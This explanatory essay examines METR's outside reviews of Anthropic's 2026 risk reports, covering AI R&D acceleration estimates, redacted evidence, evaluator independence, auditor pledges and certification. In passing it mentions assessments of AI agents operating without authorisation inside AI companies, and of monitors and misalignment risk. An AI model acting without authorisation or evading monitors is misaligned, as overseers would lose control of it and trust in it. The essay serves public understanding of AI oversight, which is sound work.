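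In the internal version, Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from that version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. This is less than 2, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public learned how close the figure was to 2 only because METR published it.

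The system card is of limited help. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) dates the Opus 5.5 figure to about the end of September, so that figure can't be the source of a claim Anthropic made in August.

METR had meanwhile begun a much larger study. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and analysed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

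The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. METR compared the speed at which Anthropic's scores have risen since October 2025 with the earlier speed:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year before.

METR's central estimate of the acceleration was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An acceleration of 1.9 means that scores that used to rise by 10 points a year now rise by 19. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

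METR concluded from all its evidence that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year ago. It left out the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

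METR also guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one, and AI would multiply that by about 1.7 (2 / 1.2). So Anthropic's August sentence could be literally true of AI's own contribution even if overall progress had doubled. A record of such a claim should state whether it refers to AI's contribution or to overall progress.

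METR still concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but said the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The difference between "less than 2" and "roughly 2" could therefore have affected which of the company's rules applied. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

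### The redacted evidence

Anthropic allowed METR to publish its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason for the redactions, which was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR responded with a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

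Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. An account of how a leading company sped up its research could help competitors do the same, which should concern anyone worried about the pace of AI. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and an outsider can't tell how much of the missing evidence relates to each concern.

Anyone can examine the reasoning behind the index, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue. He would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them in exchange for getting the assessment at all, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version.

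METR still had doubts after seeing everything, including the redacted evidence. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about how to combine it. Publishing all of it would have let more people debate the interpretation but might not have produced a more precise answer.

### What METR's access adds

METR (2026) reviewed the February 2026 risk report's section on automated research and noticed that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey counted one missing response as a "no". The public could not have discovered this from the summary alone.

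METR's larger objection was that the survey provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such surveys inaccurately. Even if 20 randomly chosen employees all say that a model can't replace a junior researcher, up to 14% of all employees could still disagree, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/20)).

METR agreed with the February conclusion that the risk was very low, but would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. Later evidence persuaded it, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field of research. In both the February and the October reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's rating but rejected the case for it. Outsiders can treat such a review as support for the rating, but not as a sign that the risk report is reliable.

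A review can also lead a company to recheck its own records. Anthropic found its fourth cyber incident while collecting transcripts for METR (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

Readers still have to trust that Anthropic gave METR accurate data and left out nothing important. In the October review, METR could compare the public version with the internal one, but had no separate access to the logs behind either. In the November assessment, it could question staff and analyse data, which made an honest mistake by Anthropic easier to catch. Readers must also trust METR's interpretation of evidence they can't see. A signed hash of each file METR received would at least let a later investigator, such as a court, establish which evidence METR had.

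### Is METR independent enough?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the writer SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have a conflict of interest.

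METR's published findings are good evidence that it doesn't simply repeat what Anthropic wants. It called one section of a risk report far from adequate and found that another had understated the acceleration. But critical findings don't resolve the concern about authority, since Anthropic could decline to renew the arrangement after a review it disliked, and METR knows this.

Anthropic has since changed the terms. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. It also set out requirements for evaluators, including that they should hold no shares in the company. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), adds that the team has six members, with company laptops and desks. Anthropic gave up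 its veto over the team's publications. It can still require redactions in narrow categories that it defined in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

The November assessment evidently had looser terms, since METR writes that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" from it. Later assessments will show whether Anthropic redacts less of the evidence under the narrower categories.

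Anthropic says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the company's board, has been able to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. This internal safeguard takes some control over the choice of reviewers away from the managers whose work is under review, but it doesn't go as far as having a regulator choose them.

METR has also written a risk assessment itself instead of reviewing a company's. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk of AI agents operating without authorisation inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This approach lets the assessor choose the question and compare companies. METR also stated that, except where it noted otherwise, no additional redacted information had been important to its conclusions, so readers of that report are much better able to evaluate it than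 readers of the November assessment were to evaluate that one.

### July's evidence and December's models

Publication dates make the reviews look more current than they are. The October review appeared more than three months after the coverage date of the report it examined. By then Anthropic had released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and METR's agreement that the risk was low did not apply to either model.

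By 5 December, nearly five months had passed since the coverage date. If METR is right about the acceleration, Anthropic made as much progress in that time as it used to make in more than nine months. METR agreed mainly because capabilities were limited, so its agreement goes out of date faster than it would if it had rested on well-tested safeguards. The November assessment uses evidence up to 29 October, but it mostly concerns the speed of research and does not update the October opinion on misalignment.

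Anyone who cites a review should therefore give the models, the danger and the coverage date. "METR agreed in October 2026 that Anthropic's models are low-risk" is wrong on all three. A correct version is "METR's best guess was that the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment."

### Auditors by 31 December

More companies will soon have outside reviewers. In September 2026 Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies voluntarily pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to form internal safety teams. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline,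 so at first auditors may have little to check a company against except its own rules.

The word "auditor" could describe both the three people who read one document for the October review and the people who did months of work for the November assessment. AVERI, the institute that tested Gemini in an enclave, had addressed this ambiguity in a January 2026 proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing*. It defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep and secure access to non-public information.

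AVERI also proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves. They range from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification designed to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. The October review would probably not meet AVERI's definition of an audit, since METR did not examine the evidence behind the report. The November assessment comes much closer on access, but METR was estimating a quantity, and no standard exists for how fast a company's research may accelerate.

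If the six companies published the level of each audit, the public could at least compare the audits. The commitment to hire auditors doesn't by itself determine how much they will see or what they may publish.

### What certification would need

METR's reviews are not certificates, and METR doesn't present them as such. Four things would have to exist before a review could become one.

| Requirement | What exists in December 2026 | What is missing |
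|---|---|---|
| A standard | Companies' own policies; minimum standards for internal controls due in January | Agreed criteria for acceptable catastrophic risk |
| An accredited body | Evaluators that the company selects | Somebody who checks the evaluators' competence and independence |
| A decision | A published opinion with reasons | A formal pass or fail for a named model and use |
| A means of withdrawal | New reports and reviews | Somebody with the duty to cancel a certificate when the model or the evidence changes |

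Rules for withdrawing a certificate would be especially important for AI. A certificate for the July models would have to state whether it remained valid after further training, a change of safeguards or the discovery of a new incident. Without such rules, a company could keep displaying the certificate long after the facts had changed.

Supporters of certification can point out that most readers cannot assess redacted evidence. An accredited body could examine it in private and give a decision that customers and governments could act on. Accreditation would also set a minimum level of access and independence, so that a company couldn't simply choose the least demanding reviewer. A failed audit would have consequences, whereas Anthropic did not need METR's approval to keep using the models after METR found the August argument inadequate.

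The main argument against an official pass mark is that nobody yet knows how to set it. METR doubted that the methods behind the August rating would detect a higher risk, and official approval would not make them more sensitive. A pass would also hide uncertainty that METR reported, such as an acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Developers might then focus on passing the test and neglect dangers it doesn't cover.

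Staffing is another obstacle. The November assessment occupied 2.5 people for 11 weeks, or about 28 person-weeks, and covered one question at one company. At that rate, reviewing three dangers at six companies would take about 500 person-weeks, roughly ten years for one person, and much of the work would need repeating within months. More evaluators would help, but few people have both the expertise and no ties to the companies.

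For now, the case against certifying a model's overall risk is stronger, and narrower certificates are more realistic. An accredited body could certify that a test environment had no internet connection, that monitors cover the share of internal use the developer claims, or that the deployed weights match the hash of the tested ones. Each of these claims can be checked, and each certificate has an obvious reason for withdrawal, such as a failed connection test or a new hash.
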